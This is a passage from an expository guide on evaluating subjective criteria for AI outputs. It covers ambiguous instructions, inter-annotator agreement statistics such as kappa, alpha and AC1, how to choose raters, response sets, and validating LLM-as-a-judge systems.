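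In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) give GPT-5 pairs of policies and ask it to write cases that comply with one and violate the other. An evaluator can ask for cases that fit one reading of an instruction and violate the other, and then for the reverse. If neither a model nor a colleague can produce a case that separates the two readings, the evaluator can drop one of them.

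Writing out the alternative readings with examples is probably more reliable than CoPrompter's similarity score. Dong and colleagues wrote some policies that sounded clear but would divide people in practice, and others that sounded vague but wouldn't. A language model's direct ratings didn't distinguish the two kinds, but comparing verdicts on specific cases did. This evidence is indirect because the ratings were of ambiguity, not similarity.

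The same cases can show whether a reading is specific enough to use. Dong and colleagues measure disagreement over a case as 4*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average verdict, or the share of raters who pass the case if verdicts are yes or no. Disagreement is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. Suppose ten raters score "Diversify your investments". Five of them pass it as "easy to remember", so disagreement is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. Eight pass it as using simple language, which lowers disagreement to 4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64. Nobody passes it as containing a mnemonic device, so disagreement is 0. Raters therefore agree on this case under the mnemonic reading, but the simple-language reading needs a clearer rule about investment terms. An evaluator would average disagreement over many outputs and compare readings only on the same outputs with the same raters.

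### Checking the list against real users

A list can pass both of these checks and still omit what most users mean. A model's own use of a word isn't a safe guide to that meaning, as Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*. They asked people whether requesting text with one quality should also produce another, and compared the answers with the output of two small models. Asking Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text made the result more "dishonest" 97% of the time, compared with a prompt that left the word out. When the same model edited text to make it "humorous", the result was more "demeaning" every time.

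A language model made these comparisons, and both tested models are old, so the exact rates may not apply to current models. But a model asked to list readings of "enthusiastic" is unlikely to suggest "dishonest", so its list can omit the reading it follows in practice, as well as readings users have in mind.

People who use the criterion are the better source of alternative readings. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a disagreement over essays for the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and three model judges all noticed that a candidate had failed to name a particular citation, but they disagreed about which scoring band the answer belonged in. One examiner took a strict view on all three disputed answers, the other two placed all three in the upper band, and the judges placed them in the middle. Both the strict examiner's view and that of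 the other two are consistent with the regulation.

An evaluator can look for the same pattern by having several people score a dozen outputs and write a reason for each score. If one of them fails every takeaway that lacks a concrete number, she may be using a reading that isn't on the list, such as "gives the reader one specific fact to hold on to". A single odd score could be a mistake, but if she gives the same reason for several outputs, it more likely reflects a reading.

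The evaluator can also show users the list and ask which reading they meant, with space to write in another. Saparina and Lapata recommend this combination for ambiguous requests in general. Choosing from a list is easier than explaining a preference from scratch, and the write-in space lets users add readings the list leaves out. When new users stop adding readings, the evaluator has some reason to think the list is good enough for people like them.

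### Examples that differ in only one way

A pair of examples should differ only in the feature the reading is about. Otherwise, a rater or judge may learn the wrong criterion from it. CoPrompter's pair for the mnemonic reading has this problem. The passing example is "The 50/30/20 rule: 50% needs, 30% wants, 20% savings", and the failing one is "Allocate your income into various categories based on your personal financial goals."

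Only the passing sentence has a mnemonic, but the two sentences also give different advice. The passing sentence gives everyone the same percentages, while the failing one tells readers to choose their own categories. The passing sentence is also more specific, uses plainer words and contains numbers. A judge that sees this pair might therefore pass "Save 12% of your gross income each month", which has a number but no mnemonic.

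One repair is to keep the advice and remove the rule's name: "Spend 50% of your income on needs and 30% on wants, and save 20%." This is closer, but the round, descending numbers still make the advice easier to remember, so raters might disagree about whether the sentence fails. It's hard to remove the mnemonic here without changing the advice.

A different piece of advice works better:

- Passes: "Pay the bills before the thrills."
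- Fails: "Pay the bills before the treats."

Both sentences have six words, use simple language and give practically the same advice. The failing one lacks only the rhyme. Both would pass on the simple-language reading, so the pair also shows that the two readings are separate.

One pair like this isn't enough, because a judge might decide that "mnemonic" means "rhyming". The evaluator should add a pair for another device, such as an acronym, and perhaps a borderline case with the verdict she wants. She should also check the pair for the simple-language reading. CoPrompter's passing example has seven words and the full version of its failing example has twelve, so a judge might think the criterion is about length. A better failing example would be "Utilize a budget to monitor your expenditures", which also has seven words and differs from the passing example in little except the difficulty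 of its words.

### Who chooses between the readings

If the instruction is for the author's own use, the author should choose the reading. The person who wants finance posts for her blog knows whether she meant slogans or plain sentences, or can decide when she sees the examples. She can then rewrite the criterion to match. The evaluator shouldn't choose for her just because one reading is easier to score.

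The author can decide that "easy to remember" means simple language, but that doesn't make simple sentences memorable. If her goal is for readers to recall the advice next week, she could test a few readers and might find that the slogans work better.

When the verdict affects other people, they should have a say too. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses a manager who asks a model which job applicant is the most "qualified". The word could refer to productivity, leadership or teamwork. If the model applies one reading without stating it, the manager may mistake the result for an objective assessment, and the applicants can't challenge a choice they can't see. The paper contrasts this with courts and other institutions, which usually have identifiable decision-makers and appeal procedures. An evaluation can provide some of the same accountability by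 recording who chose the reading, why, and which alternatives they rejected.

When nobody is entitled to choose one reading of an instruction, the evaluator should keep all the fair readings and score the outputs against each one. For example, a benchmark may contain instructions from thousands of anonymous users, and she can't ask what each of them meant by "engaging". Gur-Arieh and colleagues would also keep several readings when the disagreement reflects different but defensible values. They point to an experiment in which model judges disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what counted as humanity's benefit. The researchers who ran it treated such disagreement as inconsistency and tried to reduce it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that unanimous judges could be worse, because their agreement would hide that someone had made a choice.

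That argument is strongest for contested moral terms. A blog post loses little if its author settles on one meaning of "engaging", and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to pick a reading to be useful.

Dong and colleagues used simulated raters to measure the ambiguity of statements in two large public discussions, and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. This counts against a defense people sometimes give for vague wording, that it lets a group agree. Policy statements aren't writing instructions, but the result gives a team little reason to avoid spelling out its readings. The members of a marketing team might all approve "professional but fun" because each imagines something different. If they disagree once they see the examples, they would probably have disagreed about the posts anyway.

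## Measuring how far human raters agree

Once the readings are written out, an evaluator can ask several people to score the same outputs and compare their scores. *Inter-annotator agreement* is the extent to which independent raters give the same ratings to the same items.

Suppose two raters judge whether each of 100 takeaways is easy to remember. They both pass 50 and both fail 20. The first rater passes the other 30 and the second fails them. Their *raw agreement*, the share of items on which they give the same answer, is 0.70. Two people who tossed coins instead of reading the takeaways would still agree on about half of them, so most agreement statistics compare the observed agreement with an estimate of what chance would produce.

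### What each statistic counts as chance

Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Gwet's AC1 share one formula:

(*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

Here *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance. All three statistics are 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it. *E* cannot be observed. As Menzner and Leidner (2026) note in *Multi-Label Agreement*, it comes from a model of how raters would answer without any real agreement, and each statistic uses a different model.

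*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters and uses each rater's own pass rate. If they pass shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the items, then *E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), which is how often they would agree if each kept the same pass rate but ignored the content. In the example, *E* = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.40.

*Fleiss's kappa* allows more than two raters and pools all their answers into a single pass rate *p*, so *E* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For two raters it equals an older statistic, Scott's pi. In the example, the pooled pass rate is 0.65, *E* is 0.545 and the result is 0.34. Cohen's kappa is higher because it uses each rater's own pass rate, which gives a lower *E* when the rates differ. Fleiss's kappa counts a difference in strictness fully as disagreement, so it is the better choice for an evaluator who wants to know whether one rater could replace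 another.

With more than two raters, *A* is the share of pairs that agree. If four of five raters pass an output, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so agreement on that output is 0.6. The lowest possible agreement among five raters is 0.4, from a 3–2 split, because at least three of them must give the same answer.

*Krippendorff's alpha* equals 1 − *D*/*D*ₑ, where *D* is the share of pairs that disagree and *D*ₑ is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from all ratings differ. For yes-or-no questions with no missing ratings, it differs from Fleiss's kappa only by a small-sample correction, and both are 0.34 in the example. Menzner and Leidner's derivation shows that alpha for two raters matches Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa as James (2026) claims in *Counting on Consensus*.

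The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1*, which uses *E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*). The idea is that raters guess on only some items, that two guesses match half the time, and that a lopsided pass rate is a sign of little guessing. In the example, *E* is 0.455 and AC1 is 0.45. With *K* options, *E* is the sum of *π*(1 − *π*) over the options, divided by *K* − 1, where *π* is the share of ratings that chose each option. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) notes that *E* cannot exceed 0.5, even if some raters answer at random.

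The choice between these statistics depends partly on the number of raters, the missing ratings and the scale.

| Statistic | Raters | Allows missing ratings | Ordered scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Use weighted kappa |
| Fleiss's kappa | Two or more, with equal numbers of ratings per item | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes, with a suitable distance |
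| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Use AC2 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as being as serious as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when ratings are close. With linear weights, ratings of 4 and 5 earn three quarters of the credit for a match. Alpha accounts for the size of a disagreement through its distance function, which can vary with the type of question. For example, *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) uses an ordinal distance for three- and five-point scales and a same-or-different distance for yes-or-no questions. Alpha is a convenient default for subjective criteria because raters often skip items and the rubric may mix scales, and alpha can handle both.

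Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. A kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch admitted that the cutoffs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. The labels also don't apply to AC1, whose values aren't comparable with kappa's, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* explains.

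### When kappa and AC1 conflict

Suppose two raters score another 100 outputs. Both say yes on 94, each says no alone on 3, and they never both say no. Raw agreement is 0.94. Each rater says yes to 97%, so Cohen's *E* is 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.9418, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03, which is slightly below chance. For AC1, *E* is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03 = 0.0582, and the result is about 0.94, which is close to perfect agreement.

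One interpretation is that the skew distorts kappa. The raters disagreed on only six outputs, and it seems odd to call that worse than chance. Because chance agreement is already 0.94, a few outputs can change kappa a lot. If each rater had still failed three outputs but one of them had been the same, kappa would be 0.31. If two had been the same, it would be 0.66.

Kappa is also exactly zero whenever one rater gives every item the same answer, because observed and expected agreement then both equal the share of items to which the other rater gives that answer. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had two annotators check the output of a system that was mostly right. In some subsets, one annotator gave every item the same answer, and kappa was 0.000. The paper relied on raw agreement and AC1 instead and concluded that reliability was strong.

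The other interpretation is that the sample contains too few failures to show whether the raters can recognise one. Between them, they marked six outputs as failures, but never the same one. If two people ignored the outputs and said yes at random 97% of the time, their expected raw agreement and AC1 would both be about 0.94. A high AC1 therefore can't distinguish careful raters of good outputs from people who click "yes" almost every time. Menzner and Leidner raise this objection to AC1, and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes a similar problem in ratings by language models, where high raw agreement hid poor agreement beyond chance.

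The second interpretation is more useful for anyone who needs the raters to catch failures. But a kappa of −0.03 doesn't show that they can't, because they had so few failures to catch. Agreement can be calculated separately for each answer. *Positive agreement* is the share of all "yes" ratings that the other rater matched, here 188 of 194, or 0.97. *Negative agreement* is the same share for "no" ratings, here 0 of 6, but six ratings are hardly any evidence about how the raters judge failures.

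James recommends a confidence interval for every agreement score, but the interval may not reveal this problem. A common way to compute one is to resample the same outputs many times and recalculate kappa each time. No resample of these 100 outputs can contain one that both raters failed, so kappa will stay at or just below zero and the interval will look reassuringly narrow.

It is better to add outputs that are likely to fail, such as ones from a weaker model or ones the evaluator edited to break the criterion. If the raters agree on those, the low kappa came from the skew. The new kappa describes the enriched sample, so the evaluator should also report that sample's pass rate. Menzner and Leidner also advise choosing the main statistic before seeing the results and reporting at least one alternative, so that people can't pick whichever number looks best.

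### Why low agreement doesn't identify its cause

In the takeaways example, kappa was 0.40 because the first rater passed 30 takeaways that the second failed. The second rater may have wanted a mnemonic, while the first only wanted simple language. The first may have got tired and clicked "yes". Or both may have read the criterion the same way and found different sentences memorable. The counts, and every statistic calculated from them, would be the same in all three cases. The evaluator should rewrite the criterion in the first case and replace or retrain the rater in the second, but there may be nothing to fix in the third.

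The direction of the disagreements is a small clue. Here all 30 go the same way, whereas occasional slips by two equally careful raters would go both ways. McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance is larger than chance would produce. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) applied it to two automatic filters that flag controversial questions. The filters agreed on 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09. The second filter was clearly stricter, flagging 988 questions that the first let through, while the first flagged 23 that the second let through. With people, though, a one-sided pattern could mean different standards, different readings or a rater who passes everything, so the evaluator needs other evidence to tell which.

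### Asking the same person again, and asking why

If raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, their disagreements probably don't reflect settled views. An evaluator can test this by repeating some items among new ones, long enough after their first appearance that raters don't remember their earlier answers.

Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, asked five procurement experts to sort sentences from business documents by the benefit each offered a buyer: better performance, a better user experience, safety and compliance, or no explicit benefit. Each expert labelled 62 sentences twice, and the share given the same label both times ranged from about 71% to 90% across experts. Agreement between experts was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of about 0.28. The figures aren't directly comparable, because kappa corrects for chance agreement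 and the repeat rates don't, but they suggest that the experts had fairly stable views, although the least consistent expert changed more than a quarter of the repeated labels. The changes were concentrated in complex sentences, such as those that offered several benefits at once.

Self-consistency is not enough to tell whether a rater is careful. Someone who passes everything is perfectly consistent, and a careful person may well judge a borderline case differently on another day.

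Written reasons can help with both problems. When Rair and colleagues developed their categories, experts discussed sentences they had disagreed on. One was "We are deploying more police officers in the city." One expert saw a safety measure, another saw residents who would feel better, and a third thought a safer city would attract tourists and money. All three were paying attention, but each had added a step that the sentence left out, so the group adopted a rule that a benefit counts only if the sentence states it. From the labels alone, the group would have known that the experts disagreed, but not that they needed this rule.

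Raters need time to write even a one-sentence reason, so it may be enough to collect reasons for a sample of items. Reasons are more informative when raters write them before seeing anyone else's answer, because a rater who knows she is in the minority may look for a way to defend her answer.

### Looking at each criterion separately

Average agreement over a whole rubric can hide a criterion that raters disagree on. Menzner and Leidner illustrate this with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. Viewers may disagree about which animal it shows, but they will all agree that it isn't a horse or a camel. Asking about more such animals therefore raises raw agreement, even though viewers still disagree about the rabbit and the duck. In the same way, a rubric with one question about tone and nine about formatting can have high raw agreement however much the raters disagree about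 tone.

Menzner and Leidner show that, for a set of yes-or-no criteria, pooled kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, is a weighted average of the kappas for each criterion. Each weight is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of outputs that pass the criterion. A criterion that half of the outputs pass therefore counts more than eight times as much as one that 97% pass.

Rair and colleagues looked for problematic criteria before committing to gold labels. They broke three kinds of benefit into nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence mentions a financial gain. Five language models answered all nine questions for 4,699 sentences. People supplied only the category labels, so the votes show how models apply the questions.

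For each question, the researchers counted only sentences that got at least one "yes", because the many obvious "no" answers would have dominated the results. For financial gain, only 131 sentences got at least one "yes", so the models were unanimous on at least 97% of the corpus. But all five models said "yes" to only 31.3% of those 131 sentences.

The models disagreed most on three questions, splitting 3–2 on 38.2% of the relevant sentences for mandatory requirements, 35.8% for user well-being and 34.0% for brand reputation. For the other six questions, the share ranged from 22.9% to 28.9%. Rair and colleagues then tried six panels of five models, each leaving out a different one of six candidates. Mandatory requirements and brand reputation were among the three most divisive questions for every panel, so that result doesn't depend on any one model. User well-being was among the top three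 for four of the six panels.

The nine questions also overlapped. Rair and colleagues call a sentence "covered" if at least one model answered yes to at least one question. Of the 1,951 covered sentences, 64.6% engaged two or more questions, and 44.6% engaged questions from two or more categories. These counts are generous because they require a yes from only one model. If at least three models must say yes, the share of covered sentences that engage two or more questions falls to about 56%.

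Raters can also disagree because labels overlap, which is a different problem from an unclear question. Two people may agree that "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive" mentions both performance and user experience, yet choose different labels because the task allows only one. They need a rule about which benefit takes priority, not clearer definitions. Alternatively, the task could let them choose both, which the next section discusses.

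The experts, like the models, had the most trouble telling performance from user experience. Among covered sentences in the human test, they split between the two 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% for the other two pairs of benefits. This supports the finding about overlap, but it doesn't show that people would find the same three questions hardest, because the experts never answered the nine questions.

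### When the disagreement is spread over the cases

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 yes-or-no judgments that 186 physicians made for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical conversations. Each judgment was about whether a response met one of 34 criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 pairs of response and criterion. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so Fleiss's kappa would be roughly 0.36.

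Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the yes-or-no answers by source. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician accounted for only 2.4%, meaning few physicians were much more lenient than the rest. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. The remaining 81.8% of the variation was from case to case.

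The last figure must include real differences in quality as well as the noise in physicians' judgment that Borgohain and Mariathas take it to measure, since even physicians who agree with each other answer differently for a good response and a bad one. The disagreement rate can be used to separate the two roughly. When two people answer yes or no, the variance within a case averages half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11 here, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement between physicians on the same case therefore accounts for about 60% of the total variance, and quality differences between cases for about 20%.

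In a separate analysis of whether the physicians disagreed, the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation. Unlike in the persuasion study, disagreement was not concentrated in a few criteria. The wording of the criteria could still be a problem, because if all 34 were equally vague, they would have similar disagreement rates and the criterion would explain none of the variation.

The most useful result is that raters disagreed more often when information was missing. In a separate consensus process, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the user had left out context or phrased something ambiguously. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medical question itself had no certain answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree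 on how a response should handle an open medical question, but find it harder to agree when they have to imagine the patient's situation.

This suggests that evaluators can reduce disagreement by supplying the missing context. It is unclear by how much, because the labels explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also uses raw rates that aren't adjusted for the criteria. Criteria about asking the user for context had the highest disagreement of any group, at 30.0%, so some of the difference may come from the criteria rather than the conversations.

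Two gaps in the data prevent a fuller explanation of why the HealthBench physicians disagreed. In 94.1% of cases there were only two raters, so when they disagreed, nobody can tell whether one of them held an unusual view. No physician rated the same case twice, so nobody can measure how consistent each one was. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If the HealthBench physicians were similarly inconsistent, a good part of their disagreement would come from that inconsistency rather than from differing views.

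### Comparing groups of raters

Raters may also disagree because they come from different groups. If experts agree among themselves and ordinary users do too, but the two groups disagree with each other, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause. The groups could have different knowledge or different tastes, or they could understand a word differently.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured how much the choice of rater group matters in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts rated each comparison. Because the two experts disagreed about half the time, making it hard to say what "the experts" preferred, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons in which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Even in these, the two groups chose different labels, counting a tie as a label, in 23.6%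 of comparisons and opposite winners in 9.2%. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts chose opposite winners in 8.5% of 246 comparisons.

These figures show how much the labels change with different raters, but not how much of the change is due to expertise, since two pairs of crowdworkers would sometimes disagree too. An evaluator could split the four ratings for each comparison into random pairs and check whether those pairs disagree as often as the expert and crowd pairs. If they do, the disagreement comes from differences between individual raters rather than from expertise.

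The changes mostly cancelled out in the rankings. In each dataset, both groups ranked the six models in the same order. Jha argues that this was partly luck, because switching groups typically shifted a model's win rate by about two percentage points, and two neighbouring models in MultiPref were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed places 28% of the time.

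Jha estimates that ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates would have an 86% chance of at least one change in the ranking, and that a change would be nearly certain with twenty. This assumes that the shifts are independent and roughly normal, which six models are too few to establish. Still, a change seems more likely with more models, since models in the same range must then be closer together. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the individual labels are reliable, and who provided them matters to anyone who uses them one at a time, for example to train a model or check a judge.

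### How many raters, and which people

Two raters are often enough to test an objective criterion, where most disagreements are mistakes that a second look can settle. They are too few for a subjective one. If users are evenly divided over an output, two randomly chosen raters will agree half the time, and the evaluator will miss the division. Three raters will all agree 25% of the time, and five about 6%. Smaller minorities are easier to miss. If one user in five would fail an output, five raters will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

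Five raters per output is therefore a reasonable minimum for a subjective criterion, though estimating what share of users would pass a particular output takes more. An evaluator who only wants to compare two models' average scores may do better to spend the same money on more outputs with fewer raters each. As a rule of thumb, Kraus and Kroll suggest larger samples for tasks that are likely to produce more disagreement. They recommend a small pilot, which also lets the evaluator find unclear instructions before paying for the full set.

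The raters should resemble the people whose judgment the score is meant to represent. Readers of personal finance blogs are the right people to judge whether a takeaway is easy to remember, but a financial adviser is better placed to judge whether it is good advice. Kraus and Kroll recruited 86 people who matched the users of a workplace AI feature in education, language and location, and excluded six who failed an attention check. Each of 50 questions got about 16 ratings on whether it called for a subjective or value-based answer. Agreement was low, with an alpha of only 0.21, but the ratings leaned towards "yes", which was enough to choose between two filters.

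Kraus and Kroll also show that larger random subsets of their 800 ratings look more like the full set, and they take this as a sign that the full set represents all users. But this happens with any sample, including one of people who are unlike the users. Evidence that the raters represent the users has to come from how the evaluator recruited them.

Training raters until they agree can also make their ratings less valid. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to achieve high agreement. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters applied the rules consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result. For a subjective criterion, explaining the task and giving examples is better than adding rules until nobody can disagree.

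Finally, the evaluator should keep every individual rating and, if possible, publish them with an anonymous code for each rater. A majority label doesn't show whether the vote was 5–0 or 3–2. Jha wanted to study two more datasets, HelpSteer2 and PRISM, but couldn't. HelpSteer2 had published only combined scores without saying who gave them. PRISM had kept its raters separate, but no two of them had rated the same item. A useful release therefore needs overlapping ratings as well as rater codes. It should also record each rater's group, the version of the rubric they used and any reasons they wrote. Other researchers can then calculate a different statistic or compare groups that the original evaluator didn't.

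## Letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable

A rater asked whether "Use a budget to track your expenses" is easy to remember may think of two readings of the question. She would say yes if simple language is enough and no if the sentence needs a mnemonic. A yes-or-no question gives her no way to report this, so she picks one answer, and her rating looks the same as that of someone who never thought of the other reading.

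In a forced choice, a rater must pick one option. An evaluator can instead ask for a *response set*, meaning all the options the rater considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, and both.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what evaluators lose when they use forced choices to decide which model should serve as a judge. It builds on a 2024 framework by Guerdan and colleagues that counts an answer as correct if at least one reasonable interpretation supports it. To apply this framework, evaluators need to know which answers are reasonable, and response sets are a direct way to find out.

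### Two groups with the same votes

Suppose two groups of raters judge the same takeaway. In group A, 30% of the raters find both answers reasonable, and when they have to choose, half of them say yes and half say no. In group B, everyone accepts only one answer.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only yes | 40% | 55% |
| Accept only no | 30% | 45% |
| Accept both | 30% | 0% |
| Say yes when forced to choose | 55% | 55% |
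| Accept yes, alone or with no | 70% | 55% |
| Accept no, alone or with yes | 60% | 45% |

Under forced choice, 55% of raters in each group answer yes and 45% answer no. But if the evaluator passes a takeaway when at least 60% of raters accept yes as a reasonable answer, this takeaway passes with group A and fails with group B.

The difference matters here only because the threshold lies between 55% and 70%. At 50%, the takeaway would pass with both groups. The evaluator has to choose the threshold based on which mistakes are worse. Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, used 50%. A website for children might remove any comment that at least 20% of raters think could reasonably be called toxic.

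Unlike forced choices, response sets also give the evaluator a hint about why raters disagree. Many people in group A find both answers reasonable, so the criterion may be unclear. The people in group B have firm but opposing answers, which could come from different tastes, or from two readings if each half of the group follows one and hasn't noticed the other. The evaluator therefore still needs to ask for reasons.

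### From response sets to forced choices

Guerdan and colleagues' preprint, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), describes how raters get from a response set to a single answer with a *translation matrix*, F. Each column stands for a response set and each row for an option. The entries are the probabilities that a rater with that response set picks that option. This is the matrix for group A:

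| | Accepts only yes | Accepts only no | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks yes | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

To predict the share of yes votes, the evaluator multiplies each entry in the top row by the share of raters with the corresponding response set and adds the results: 1 × 0.40 + 0 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. In general, *O* = F*θ*, where *θ* lists the share of raters with each response set and *O* lists the share who pick each option.

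The *multi-label vector* lists the share of raters who accept each option. With yes listed first, it is (0.70, 0.60) for group A and (0.55, 0.45) for group B. The entries can add up to more than 1 because a rater can accept more than one option.

### Why more forced choices don't help

An evaluator with forced-choice ratings knows *O* and wants to recover *θ*. Guerdan and colleagues prove that this is possible in general only if the task is *fully specified*, meaning it has a separate option for every response set a rater could have. A plain yes-or-no question has two options for three response sets, so the evaluator has two equations and three unknowns.

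Even if she knows that raters who accept both answers split their votes evenly, she can't tell from a 55/45 vote what share of raters accept both. It could be anywhere from 0% to 90%. At 0%, 55% of the raters accept yes, as in group B. At 90%, the other 10% accept only yes, so every rater accepts yes.

The proof works for any number of options. A rater who accepts only yes has to pick yes, so the column for that response set contains a single 1. The column for a larger set is a weighted mix of these single-option columns. In group A, the 30% who accept both produce the same votes as 15% who accept only yes and 15% who accept only no. Hiring a thousand more raters would make the 55% more precise but wouldn't distinguish these two cases. Reporting the full split instead of a majority vote doesn't help either, as the README for the study's software points out, because the split still comes from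 forced choices.

A unanimous vote can be misleading too. If raters who accept both yes and no always pick yes, a 100% yes vote could come from raters who would all have accepted no as well.

The theorem assumes that raters make no mistakes and that people with the same response set for an item are equally likely to pick each option. Real raters break both assumptions, which makes it harder to infer their response sets from their votes.

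Adding a "maybe" option solves the problem for a yes-or-no question if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever they find both answers reasonable. Group A would then vote 40% yes, 30% no and 30% maybe, and the evaluator could add the yes and maybe votes to get the 70% who accept yes. With a rule such as "if both are reasonable, answer yes", she would still get the 70%, but she wouldn't learn how many people accept no.

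### How the better judge can lose

A judge model may also say yes to an item four times out of ten and no the other six, so an evaluator can describe its answers with proportions, as she does for a group of people. The table adapts an example from the preprint in which forced choice favors the wrong judge.

| | Only yes | Only no | Both | Choice if both are reasonable | Forced choice, yes/no | Accepts yes | Accepts no |
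|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 40% | 50% | 10% | No | 40/60 | 50% | 60% |
| Judge 1 | 0% | 60% | 40% | Yes | 40/60 | 40% | 100% |
| Judge 2 | 40% | 50% | 10% | Yes | 50/50 | 50% | 60% |

Judge 2 finds each answer reasonable exactly as often as the human raters do. It differs from them only in choosing "yes" when it accepts both answers. Judge 1 accepts "no" every time, much more often than the human raters do, but its forced choices happen to match theirs.

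Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of proportions is from another, with 0 for a perfect match. On the forced choices, the divergence is 0 for Judge 1 and about 0.02 for Judge 2, so Judge 1 scores better on this measure.

Comparing the multi-label vectors reverses the result. Guerdan and colleagues subtract the judge's figure for each option from the human figure, square the differences and add them up. Averaged over all items, this is their *mean squared error* (MSE). For this item, Judge 1 scores (0.50 − 0.40)² + (0.60 − 1.00)² = 0.17, and Judge 2 scores 0, a perfect match. (The preprint prints 0.01 for Judge 1 because it leaves out the "both" answers when it counts how often that judge accepts no.)

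A second theorem shows more generally that, unless one measure of agreement always improves when the other does, the two measures will rank the judges differently for some combination of judges and human ratings. Only an experiment can show how often such reversals happen and how much harm they do.

### The experiment

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks. One task was about the toxicity of comments, and four were about whether news summaries were relevant, coherent, fluent and consistent with the article. In another, judges decided whether an article supported a sentence. Two were about replies in a conversation, and three were about inferences, such as whether one sentence makes another true. The judges included GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, which are well behind today's models, so the study is more useful for deciding how to choose a judge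 than for deciding which one to choose now.

According to the preprint, each judge rated every item ten times in each format. In the forced-choice prompt, the judge was instructed to select the one option that best applied, and in the response-set prompt, to select all the options that could reasonably apply.

Guerdan and colleagues took their human ratings from existing datasets, which contained only forced choices. Their theorem shows that raters' response sets can't be worked out from forced choices, so they simulated the sets. They used a parameter, *β*, for the probability that a rater who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. The positive option is the one the evaluator is counting, such as "toxic" or "easy to remember".

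In group A, 45% of the raters say no when forced to choose, and a third of these also accept yes, so *β* is 1/3. Adding a third of the no votes to the yes votes gives 0.55 + 0.45/3 = 0.70, the correct share who accept yes. In group B, *β* is 0. The researchers measured *β* for the judges, for which they had both kinds of rating, and then tried values across the same range for people.

The judges were scored on two practical tasks. In *content filtering*, the judge decides which outputs to block, and its score is the share of its decisions that match those of the human raters. In *prevalence estimation*, the judge estimates how many outputs have some property, and its score is the difference between its estimate and the human one.

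A judge can accurately estimate how many outputs people would block and still block the wrong ones. Suppose people would block 20 of 100 outputs, and the judge also blocks 20, but only 12 are outputs that people would block. Its estimate of the prevalence is exactly right, but it makes the wrong decision on 16 outputs, because it blocks 8 that people would allow and allows 8 that people would block.

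For each measure of agreement, the researchers found the judge that scored best on it. They then checked how much worse this judge did on the practical tasks than the judge that was actually best at them. They compared several types of measure:

- Hit rate, kappa and alpha compare the raters' most common forced choice with the judge's.
- KL divergence and similar measures compare the full split of forced choices.
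- Coverage checks whether the judge gives an answer that enough raters accept.
- MSE compares the multi-label vectors.

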